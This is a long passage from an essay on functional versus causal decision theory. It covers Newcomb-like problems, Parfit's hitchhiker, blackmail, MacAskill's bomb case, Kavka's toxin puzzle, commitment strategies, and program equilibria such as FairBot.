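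A reader objected that the copies would have to doubt what the experimenter told them. They will reliably reason alike only if they are told the same thing, but what they are told is true of only one of them, because the other will lose her winnings. So each has to consider that her future self might receive the other player's winnings. The reader treated the game as if a fair coin would decide whether the players swapped payoffs, and chose to cooperate.

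A follower of CDT with that doubt would cooperate too. Suppose the chance of a swap is 50 per cent. If the copy cooperates, cooperating brings 3, while defecting brings either 5 or 0, an average of 2.5. If the copy defects, cooperating brings 2.5 on average and defecting brings 1. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whatever the copy does, provided the chance of a swap is above 40 per cent.

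The objection exposes a real flaw in the story, but one that is easy to repair. If the experimenter never merges the copies, lets each keep her own winnings, and only erases their memories of the game, he can tell both of them the same true story. A follower of CDT again defects, and FDT agents still do better. The reader who had defended better world models instead drew a causal arrow from his own act to his copy's.

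### The hitchhiker and an imperfect driver

The hitchhiker case is closer to ordinary life, because the driver is only a good judge of people. Suppose she has probability *p* of judging a traveller correctly, both when he would pay and when he wouldn't. Being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to him, the fare is $1,000, and nobody will ever hear whether he paid.

The traveller is now standing at the cash machine. The driver predicted what his decision procedure would produce in exactly this situation. If its output is "pay", she rescues him with probability *p* and he is left with $999,000. If its output is "keep the money", she rescues him only when she misjudges him. He should therefore pay when

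999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p)

This is true when *p* is above about 50.03 per cent. By the same reasoning, the largest fare he could credibly promise is 1,000,000 × (2 − 1/*p*).

| Driver's accuracy | Average value if he would pay $1,000 | Average value if he would refuse | Largest fare he would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 | $333,333 |
| 75% | $749,250 | $250,000 | $666,667 |
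| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 | $989,899 |

The businessman who followed CDT and had a 2 per cent chance of exposure could not credibly promise even $600. An FDT agent with no reputation could credibly promise a third of a million dollars to a driver whose predictions are right only 60 per cent of the time. The amount he can promise depends on how well the driver can predict whether he will pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full. But some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both transparent boxes. One explanation is that refusing to pay someone who saved your life is wrong. If so, the widespread feeling that the traveller should pay may reflect moral disapproval of cheating, which would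 make it weaker support for FDT than it first appears.

### True beliefs that the agent does not use

Yudkowsky and Soares use an old story to show that knowing all about predictors may not help an agent who follows CDT, although a defender of CDT might expect the agent to take them into account. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already written down the city where he predicts the man will be, and his predictions are perfect. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and he values his life at $1,000,000.

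An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000 it would cost to flee. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. While he expects to stay, Aleppo seems safer, but once he plans to flee, Damascus does.

Someone then offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how it will land, so using it to choose the city would give him a 50 per cent chance of surviving. A follower of CDT turns it down because, however likely he thinks it is that Death will be in Damascus, one of the two cities always seems to offer at least an even chance for free. Yet he also believes, correctly, that Death will be in whichever city he chooses without the coin. Learning more about Death would not help him, because he already has all the relevant facts.

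### Acts the agent knows to be worse

Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He mainly objects that FDT recommends acts that the agent knows will leave her worse off. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain he will never face a similar situation again. FDT may tell him to refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

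FDT does not always recommend refusing blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the victim can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays. In Schwarz's case, if ruin would cost $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in a million people who would refuse.

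Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he denies that FDT agents simply do better. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count the occasions when blackmailers leave them alone.

In his other example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT has no children and a much better life.

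Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They might exclude this case because the man's existence depends on what his father did, but the outcome of the twin prisoner's dilemma also depends on what somebody else does. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness.

Schwarz would rather build a causal agent who cares about other people. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose a prisoner cares about her twin's years as much as her own. If she expects her twin to stay silent, she will too, because their combined sentence is then two years rather than the ten it would be if she confessed. If her twin confesses, the total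 is ten whatever she does. MacIntosh similarly proposes that agents should change what they want.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if the simulation chose the right-hand one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. The predictor left a note explaining all this and saying that the prediction was that she would take the right-hand box.

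Under FDT, the woman should take the left-hand box. If her decision procedure output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, in which case there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the best one. By this principle the woman should go right, because she can see that going left means burning to death and going right means losing $100.

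Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that we should judge the choice by the probabilities the agent had before she saw the bomb. On average, people who would go left do better unless dying this way is worse for them than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compared focusing on the person who meets the bomb to criticising a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses.

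MacAskill objected that old probabilities are often the wrong ones to use. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and likes hummus better. She should choose hummus. Demski replied that his approach gives the same answer, because her best plan from the start was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. The best plan usually has her do what looks best when the time comes, but it may not when someone has predicted how she would respond to new information.

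Another commenter noticed that the case does not specify what the simulated woman saw. If the simulated woman saw no bomb, she would have gone left for free, so a real woman who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never considered what she would do on seeing a bomb, so even an updateless agent goes right. If the simulated woman saw a bomb, the real one cannot be sure she is not the simulation. A purely selfish person might then go right, since only the real woman can burn. The commenter conceded that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, although human values may well include it.

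*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's data only if he expects it to pay a ransom. A company that always refuses to pay will usually be left alone, but refusing will be expensive if the criminal misjudges it and attacks. According to the essay, critics of FDT judge the decision in that unlucky case, while defenders judge the policy as a whole, and the meaning of "rational" does not settle who is correct.

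A traveller who pays in the hitchhiker case confirms the driver's prediction, whereas a woman who takes the left-hand box after seeing the bomb proves wrong a predictor that almost never errs. One can therefore accept FDT's advice about the driver and reject its advice about the bomb, as a follower of Gauthier's later theory would. Unlike the traveller, the woman is about to be much worse off for having formed her intention to take the left-hand box, so she would abandon it and pay $100. The predictor would foresee this, so she could expect to lose $100 nearly every time, which is a small loss compared with burning.

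### Who else is computing the function?

An FDT agent has to know which other people and things depend on her decision procedure. MacAskill points out that someone can predict an agent's choice without using anything like a copy of her. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance just by asking where people come from. An agent's choice does not affect her nationality, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since its supporters wanted to justify taking one box. Demski doubts that taking one box is right when the prediction is so crude.

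MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things compute the same function. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer that ours shows without one, and omit it wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if people there read the sign as we do, but the same function if they read it the opposite way. We can't tell which interpretation is right by examining only the insides of the calculators.

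*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT as originally stated leaves this undefined, and proposes a more practical test. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making, relabelling inputs and outputs if necessary, as we can easily do with the two calculators. She weighs each apparent match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if she expects to gain by it.

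An agent who follows FDT can find matches with her own decision procedure by inspecting code, by testing two systems on many inputs to see whether they ever differ, or by running randomised trials of someone who claims to predict her. These methods work well for copies and faithful simulations. She may find no reliable match with a human judge of character, in which case she does what CDT recommends.

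### Supposing what cannot be true

Even an agent who knows exactly where her function appears has to work out what would follow if it had a different output. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals. Mathematics fixes what a function produces from a given input, so all but one of the outputs she considers are impossible, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this problem as perhaps the largest open one for FDT.

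The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that FDT often depends on questions that have no answer. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her brother, who thinks much as she does but not identically, so his decision procedure is a different function. To apply FDT, she must know whether his function's output would change if hers had an output that it cannot have. Bentham's Bulldog thinks no fact could settle this, and concludes that FDT usually gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem, since predictors rarely run exact copies of people either.

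One possible repair uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent asks how well she would expect to do if she learned that her procedure had a certain output. The essay's objection is that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. In Yudkowsky's gum case, learning that her procedure tells her to chew would make her think she probably has the dangerous gene, so she would give up gum for no good reason.

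Schwarz adds that in mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would let us prove both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. He asks why the agent does not instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes two boxes, which is at least possible. But she would still need to know whether her twin or her brother would then be that kind of person too.

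Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. They also note that people manage to think about how their choices relate to other people's predictions. An agent who is still deciding is in a similar position to the mathematicians, because she does not yet know what her decision procedure will produce. The comparison helps less if she knows herself well enough to prove what she will do.

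There has been some progress on reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. Demski points to logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. So far, though, it has produced something closer to EDT than to the suppositions FDT needs. He thinks the problem would be reason enough to reject FDT if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. For instance, if an agent is a deterministic program, CDT also requires imagining her doing something she could not have done.

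Pearl explained how to learn causal connections from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence in general. The problem of logical counterfactuals has no accepted solution. This matters little for an exact copy of the agent, since the two must have the same output. The calculation for the hitchhiker is less secure, because it assumes that the driver's accuracy comes entirely from tracking what the traveller will decide. If she is partly responding to his accent or his clothes, he needs to know how much her judgement would have changed if he had decided differently, and FDT does not yet include a method for finding out.

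## Causal agents that commit themselves in advance

Even if a traveller cannot tell how much a driver's judgement of him depends on his decision procedure, he can work out what would happen if he signed a contract. Many defenders of CDT accept that an agent benefits from being someone who will keep a promise or take only one box. They would keep CDT but apply it earlier. They think an agent who expects others to predict her should look for a commitment, a step she can take now that makes the later act certain or more likely. CDT recommends that step whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

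In the hitchhiker case, if the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about whether a traveller will pay, a traveller who would pay has an expected payoff $979,010 higher than one who would refuse. A causal agent who is still in the desert should therefore be willing to give up anything worth less than that to become a traveller who will pay.

### Penalties, habits and new code

The simplest commitment is a penalty. Suppose the traveller gives the driver his watch as security, and it is worth $1,500 to him but very little to anyone else. At the cash machine, he can pay $1,000 to get the watch back or keep the money and lose the watch, so he pays. A written promise works the same way if a court might enforce it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the driver would sue and win, a penalty of more than $10,000 is enough. The traveller follows CDT both in the desert and in town, but he needs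 something to pledge and a way for the driver to collect it.

A habit changes the person instead of the payoffs. Suppose a man who always pays what he owes loses $200 a year on debts he could have dodged. If he has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of needing a driver like Parfit's, the habit brings him about $979 a year on average, so he has a good causal reason to cultivate it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) likewise describes being a certain kind of person as a habit that one builds up over time and that causes others to react differently. Chris Leong replied in a comment that trying to cultivate a habit is not the same as being that kind of person. The difference matters if the driver can see that the traveller would drop his habit in town. MacIntosh's reversion problem applies to any habit that a person can drop after benefiting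 from it.

A program that can edit its own code can commit itself more reliably, because it can replace whatever part of itself would later refuse to pay. Soares claimed at the start of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued that the standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate. They saw more promise in policy selection, in which an agent chooses a whole plan for responding to what it might observe.

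### Can an intention bind?

People cannot edit their code, and they often have nothing to pledge. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about whether someone can commit herself just by making up her mind. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will reliably detect whether she has the intention. If she does, she will have the money by morning and can keep it whether or not she drinks. She may not use outside help such as a bet, a penalty or hypnosis.

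She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But she knows tonight that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and will see that drinking can only make her ill. Kavka concluded that she cannot form the intention, because people intend to do things for reasons that favour doing them, and she only has a reason to have the intention. Parfit thought much the same about the traveller who cannot decide to keep his promise. A follower of CDT would prefer to form the intention tonight and change her mind tomorrow, but if she expects to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink.

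Some philosophers think a rational person can be more resolute than this. Chrisoula Andreou examines several arguments for that view in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. One is that if the woman settled the question last night and has learned nothing since, she may have no reason to reopen it. This argument seems too weak here, because she knew last night that she would have a strong reason to reopen it. Another is that we should assess ways of deliberating before we assess acts. If the way of deliberating that works best for her sometimes leads her to act against her current preferences, it may be rational for her to follow it even then. That is close to Gauthier's position, and Parfit's objections to Gauthier apply to it as well.

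Resolutions do have some force in ordinary life. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), points out that someone who tells herself to get up early tomorrow may do so because of that, even if she doesn't feel like it in the morning. One of Schmied's readers said he would give up a few hundred dollars, or even a larger sum that he didn't need to live on, because his past self would have wanted him to, but he would not burn to death for that reason.

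If resolutions are like this, they limit what the traveller can credibly promise, just as his reputation does. A man who keeps his resolutions only when doing so costs him $300 or less can get a lift for $200 but not for $1,000. Someone might also be able to intend to drink the toxin because breaking a resolution would bother her more than a day's illness. That would give her a reason to drink it, and CDT would recommend doing so. Kavka's puzzle remains for anyone who lacks such feelings.

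### One predictor on Monday, another on Wednesday

Even an agent that can rewrite itself perfectly cannot affect a prediction that someone has already made. Suppose a program that follows CDT will face Newcomb's problem twice on Thursday, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. The first predictor reads its code on Monday and then decides whether to fill her opaque box. On Tuesday the program can rewrite itself. The second predictor reads the new code on Wednesday and then decides whether to fill hers. Each predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

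On Tuesday, the program uses CDT to compare the agents it could become. Let *p* be the probability that the first predictor has filled her opaque box.

| What the new agent does | Expected from the first predictor | Expected from the second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes each time | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Takes one box each time | $1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| Takes one box only from the second predictor | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $990,000 |

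The last option is best whatever *p* is. The program therefore becomes an agent that takes one box from Wednesday's predictor and both boxes from Monday's. Writers on LessWrong call this kind of agent "Son-of-CDT".

The first predictor can probably foresee on Monday that the program will turn into an agent that takes both of her boxes, so she leaves the opaque one empty. The new agent can then expect $11,000 from her and $990,000 from the second predictor, or $1,001,000 in total. An agent that had followed FDT all along could expect $1,980,000.

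CDT gives the program no reason to rewrite itself to take one box from the first predictor too. She would have foreseen the rewriting and filled the box, but by Tuesday she has already filled it or left it empty, and CDT does not count the rewriting as a way to change that. As Soares put it in the comments on *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, CDT "can't retrocommit". People who take both boxes often say they wish they had committed to taking one but missed their chance. Soares thought they should act as they would have committed themselves to act, which requires a different decision theory.

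The same limit applies to copies. Suppose someone will copy the program on Wednesday and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. How the program rewrites itself on Tuesday will determine what the copy does, so the program has a causal reason to become an agent that cooperates with later copies of itself. Now suppose someone made the copy on Monday, and each program rewrites itself on Tuesday without being able to read the other's new code. Neither rewrite affects the other, so both programs become agents that defect against each other.

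### When the gap matters

The program gives up $1,000 by committing to take one box, so it should commit if this raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. For Wednesday's predictor, the increase is 98 points. For Monday's predictor it is zero, but only because she will never look at the code again. Suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that she will reread it on Wednesday and refill or empty the box accordingly. Committing to take one box would then gain the program $9,800 on average and cost it $1,000, so it should commit. She can foresee this on Monday, so she fills the box then.

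This helps to explain why the gap seldom matters to people. Our friends and employers keep revising their opinions of us, so a change we make today can still affect most of the judgements we care about. Schmied argues that hardly anyone has predicted our earlier selves in enough detail to tell whether we would later adopt FDT or only bind ourselves from some point onwards. In a comment on DiGiovanni's post, Leong called the difference between FDT and the rules CDT agents would adopt "typically just a technicality".

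Whether a causal agent has reason to commit itself against a threat depends on when the blackmailer copied its code, not on when he acts. Suppose he copies the code on Monday and plans to decide on Wednesday whether to threaten the agent with $1,000,000 of damage unless it pays $1,000. Making the threat costs him a little, so he will do it only if he expects to be paid. He will consult Monday's copy and won't look at the agent again. On Tuesday, the agent considers rewriting itself to refuse. Rewriting cannot affect his decision, because he will base it on the old code. If he threatens the agent anyway, refusing would cost it $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The agent therefore keeps its policy of paying, and the blackmailer, who can work this out from the copy, sends his threat.

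A commenter on Schmied's essay, whom Schmied calls Eliezer (apparently Yudkowsky), wrote that Son-of-CDT "loses all precommitment races". In such a race, each agent tries to commit itself first so that the others have to adapt. For example, on Monday an older agent might commit to attacking any agent descended from CDT that refuses to hand over most of its property. Nothing a new agent of that kind does on Tuesday can make the commitment unprofitable in retrospect. An agent that already followed FDT might be safer, if the older agent could foresee that it would refuse.

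Under CDT, an agent should therefore commit itself early and in general terms, before it knows who will read it. If it waits, its commitment can't influence anyone who read the agent beforehand and never does so again.

### Programs that read each other

The best commitment is often conditional. An agent who commits to cooperating with everyone can be exploited, so she would rather commit to cooperating only with those who will do the same. Computer programs can do this if they can read each other's code.

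Suppose Alice and Bob face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other before it chooses. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the simplest solution to several writers, including Preston McAfee in 1984 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Alice submits a program that cooperates if Bob's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If Bob submits the same program, they get 3 each. If either switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs are what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

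Alice needs only causal reasoning to choose this program. Suppose she thinks Bob will submit the matching program with probability *m* and otherwise one that always defects. Her expected payoff from submitting the matching program is 3*m* + (1 − *m*), or 1 + 2*m*, while a program that always defects would get her 1. The matching program is therefore better if there is any chance that Bob will submit it too. If they both submit programs that always defect, however, neither can gain by switching alone, so defection is also an equilibrium.

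The matching program is fragile. If Bob adds a harmless comment to his code or writes it in another programming language, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Critch (2016) studied a sturdier program called FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

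When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. One would expect both proof searches to fail, because each seems to depend on the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why FairBot cooperates with its copy. Let C be the statement that it does. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of C, so one can prove from its code that if C has a proof, then C is true. According to the theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove C. The argument uses a sentence S, constructed to mean "if S has a proof, then C is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can verify that proof and combine it with the meaning of S to prove C, and if C has a proof, C is true. So if S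 has a proof, C is true. This is what S means, so the system has proved S. Since S has a proof, C is true, and FairBot cooperates.

Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. This version also covers programs that differ from each other, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. FairBot is hard to exploit because there is no valid proof that an opponent will cooperate if that opponent is going to defect.

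Caspar Oesterheld later found a simpler method that uses simulation. As Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, the program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time. The other 99 per cent of the time, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 100 runs on average. Each earlier run then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If Alice used a program that always defects against this one, she would get only 1.04 on average. A program that defects some of the time would also get her less than 3.

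Critch thought that programs like FairBot showed CDT to be inadequate for agents that read each other's code. If two FairBots on computers in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other. Judged by its causal effects, printing "defect" would therefore get a FairBot 5 instead of 3. But no program can get 5 by defecting against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. Critch compared this to Newcomb's problem and concluded that we need to rethink what an optimal decision is for an algorithm whose code others can read.

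DiGiovanni replies that none of this requires giving up CDT. A causal agent in Alice's position can choose to submit FairBot because Bob's program will read it and respond. He accepts that a causal agent will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where her only options are to cooperate or defect. He also suggests reading Critch charitably, as claiming only that a CDT agent does not reason about how its decision logically determines its own algorithm.

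Critch considers what a program should print once it is running, while DiGiovanni considers which program Alice should submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the theory of program equilibrium does not address Critch's question, since it assumes that the designers are rational and does not explain how the programs themselves should reason or learn. DiGiovanni's reply works as long as someone chooses the program before the other side reads it. If Bob read Alice's own code on Monday and will never look again, her options are as limited as those of the program that rewrote itself on Tuesday.

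Conditional programs also leave some conflicts unresolved. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and get nothing if their demands total more than that. Each can commit to a demand before seeing the other's. Alice thinks Bob either has committed to demanding half or will accept whatever she leaves him. If she thinks the chance that he will accept is above 62.5 per cent, she expects more from demanding $80 than from demanding $50. If Bob reasons the same way about her, both demand $80 and get nothing.

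DiGiovanni doubts that FDT would reliably prevent this. Two agents may both follow FDT and still reason so differently about bargaining that neither's demand depends on the other's. Each would also have an incentive to keep its demand independent, since an agent that waits to see what its opponent wants is easier to exploit.

### Has the agent given up CDT?

Soares and DiGiovanni agree that causal agents would bind themselves, but disagree about whether they would still be following CDT afterwards. In Soares's example, a job candidate who knows she will be timid in the interview arrives looking shy, and one who knows she will be bold arrives looking confident. A confident candidate gets a job worth $100,000 however she then behaves. A shy one gets nothing if she is timid, and if she is bold the interviewers laugh at her, which costs her $10. Once the interview has begun, being timid is never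 worse and may save $10. A causal candidate will therefore be timid, and because she can foresee this, she arrives looking shy.

If she thinks about it before the interview, CDT tells her to commit to being bold. Soares said that keeping this commitment would involve something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni calls this misleading. The commitment limits what she can do in the interview, so she does not violate CDT by being bold.

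His answer fits a commitment that removes the other option, as a drug or a locked door might. It fits less well if she could still be timid, thinks about it, and is bold only because she decided to be. The program that rewrote itself on Tuesday is a harder case, because on Thursday it still compares its options, but no longer by their causal effects. Soares thought that after a few changes like this, an agent's decision procedure probably wouldn't look like CDT, even though CDT had recommended each change.

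DiGiovanni compares CDT with consequentialism, the view that right acts are those with the best consequences. A consequentialist may follow strict rules because she expects doing so to have the best consequences, and DiGiovanni thinks it would be misleading to call her anything else. He likewise treats CDT as a standard for judging choices, including the choice of how to make later ones.

A commenter called interstice disagreed with DiGiovanni, and they discussed a case known as counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid her on tails. Before the toss, a causal agent would commit to paying, since that is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that hears of the game only after the coin has landed tails has nothing to gain by paying.

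DiGiovanni had meant the second situation, in which the agent has had no chance to commit itself. Interstice answered that an agent that doesn't know what is coming has a reason to make a commitment covering all such cases. DiGiovanni agreed that commitments can have causal benefits, but denied that this gives an agent any reason to behave the same way where its commitment could not have influenced anyone. Both still expected a foresighted causal agent to pay in many cases like this, and neither thought CDT would tell an agent to pay if it had made no commitment and had already seen the coin land tails.

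Under a rule Meacham proposed in a 2010 paper, agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, even if they never had a chance to commit themselves. Greene worries that the rule's advice depends on when we imagine the binding happening, and the program that faces two predictors illustrates this. If we imagine the program binding itself on Sunday, it should take one box from each predictor, but if we imagine it doing so on Tuesday, it should take one box only from the second. Schmied regards Meacham's rule as FDT's closest relative in academic philosophy and thinks the two make the same recommendations, leaving aside how each works out what would happen if the agent chose differently.

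Schmied proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment. He asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. He claims that anyone who does this becomes a follower of FDT in practice, without having to believe that it is rational to pay the driver or refuse the blackmailer. Decision theory would then describe which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would describe how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied offers this as a way to settle the practical dispute, but in the summary of his series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he calls it a starting point and says that the full theory also depends on claims about what is real.

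The reader he addresses as Eliezer objected that a causal agent who makes this commitment turns into Son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT in how it treats Monday's predictor. In another comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran thought CDT and FDT could both be right, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT identifies the rational algorithm for making decisions. In Newcomb's problem, the best algorithm does not produce the best act, much as the best moral rules sometimes forbid the act with the best results. Supporters of FDT reject this compromise because they think paying the driver is itself the rational act.

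Schmied also says he left the great commitment vague on purpose. When a reader worried about locking in a bad commitment, he replied that if it turns out to require something crazy, people can decide that they never meant anything like that. This vagueness makes the commitment safer to adopt, but also weaker. A traveller at the cash machine could decide that he never meant to commit to giving a stranger $1,000 for nothing, and a driver who is good at reading faces would have seen in the desert that he might do this.

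## Whether the change belongs in the model or in the decision rule

A program that uses causal decision theory defects against a copy of itself made on Monday because its causal model has no arrow from its own choice to the copy's. A reader who replied to Soares in 2014 thought the model was wrong. If the copy's choice varies with the program's, the reader argued, the model should have an arrow between them, and the do() operation would then favor cooperation. Soares agreed that the program should cooperate, but denied that a model with such an arrow is causal.

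### One game, three graphs

The do() operation works well for the barometer because pushing the needle down doesn't change the weather. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* shows how the same operation causes trouble when two copies play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an experimenter has made both players from one template, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The graph has arrows from the template to each player's choice and from each choice to the agent's payoff. The agent can use this graph in several ways.

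She might set only her own choice. This cuts the arrow from the template to her choice, so in her model the copy cooperates with the same probability whatever she does. If that probability is 1/2, she expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so she defects. She is right about physical influence, since the copy would not change its choice if someone forced her hand onto the "cooperate" button. But the copy runs the same program on the same inputs, so it defects too and she gets 1. Her estimate for defecting was too high because it included a chance of getting 5, which would require the two identical programs to behave differently.

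She might instead add an arrow from her choice to the copy's. Setting her choice then changes the copy's too, so she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and she cooperates. But this graph implies that the person who seized her hand would also change what happens in the other room. The copy reasons as she does, so it will draw an arrow from its choice to hers. A single graph with both arrows would contain a loop, which standard causal graphs do not allow.

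Finally, she might leave the original arrows alone and set the template. Both choices then change together, so she again cooperates. Every arrow is now correct, since a different template would have made both players different. However, the experimenter finished the template before she began to think, so nothing she does now can alter it. She could instead take the node to stand for the abstract function that both players compute, as a follower of FDT does, but no one can physically change an abstract function.

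| What the agent sets | Arrow between the choices | Advice | Mistake about physical influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | None | Defect | None |
| Her own choice | From hers to the copy's | Cooperate | Forcing her hand would change the copy's choice |
| The shared procedure | None | Cooperate | She can now change what was settled before she began |

### The exchange in 2014

In the comments on *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a commenter began by adding an arrow to the causal graph between his act and a perfect copy's, because he could not justify assuming that the two were independent. Soares replied that the connection is real but not causal. An agent who uses do() in effect imagines replacing herself with a fixed act while everyone else keeps reasoning about her as she was. This is harmless unless other people have a model of how she decides. Soares thought the difficulty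 came from not knowing what to suppose when we imagine a deterministic program giving an output that it does not give, and that it had little to do with causes running backwards in time.

The reader still thought that the part of the agent that models the physical world should deal with this before the agent applies do(). He judged a causal graph by whether a missing arrow means that two things are independent. He also proposed that an agent should intervene on a node only if she built the graph on the assumption that she could. Soares's graph of the copies gives the right answer if the agent intervenes on the template. If she intervenes on her own choice, it gives the wrong answer unless an arrow runs from her choice to the copy's.

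He described two versions of Newcomb's problem to show how the right map depends on the facts. In both, the psychologist Paul Ekman, an expert on facial expressions, is an imperfect predictor. In the first, Ekman reads everything the agent has written about decision theory up to a certain date, fills the boxes, and then lets her choose. In the second, he watches her face while she presses a button that he cannot see. The reader thought the cases call for different responses, because the agent's present thoughts can influence Ekman only in the second.

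Soares answered that they mostly agreed. He said that do() gives the right answer once an agent has the correct graph, and that the hard part is working out which graph to draw. He maintained only that the correct graph includes connections most people would not call causal, and that an agent who draws it has therefore gone beyond a purely causal theory.

The reader's test does not settle which graph to draw. In Yudkowsky's gum case, chewing is correlated with throat abscesses, and an arrow from the gene to chewing accounts for part of that correlation. In the game between copies, the arrows from the template account just as well for the correlation between the copies' acts. Setting the agent's act cuts the incoming arrow in both cases, so the reader needs a reason to correct the result in one and accept it in the other. His rule about where to intervene provides one if the agent can set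 the template but not her genes. Someone who defects against the copy will reply that the agent can set neither.

### Spohn's early decision

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already published a careful defence of a similar position. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual explanation for why causal agents win less money in Newcomb's problem, which is that the game rewards irrationality. By the time of *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), this explanation sounded self-pitying to him, and he thought that causal decision theorists should take one box.

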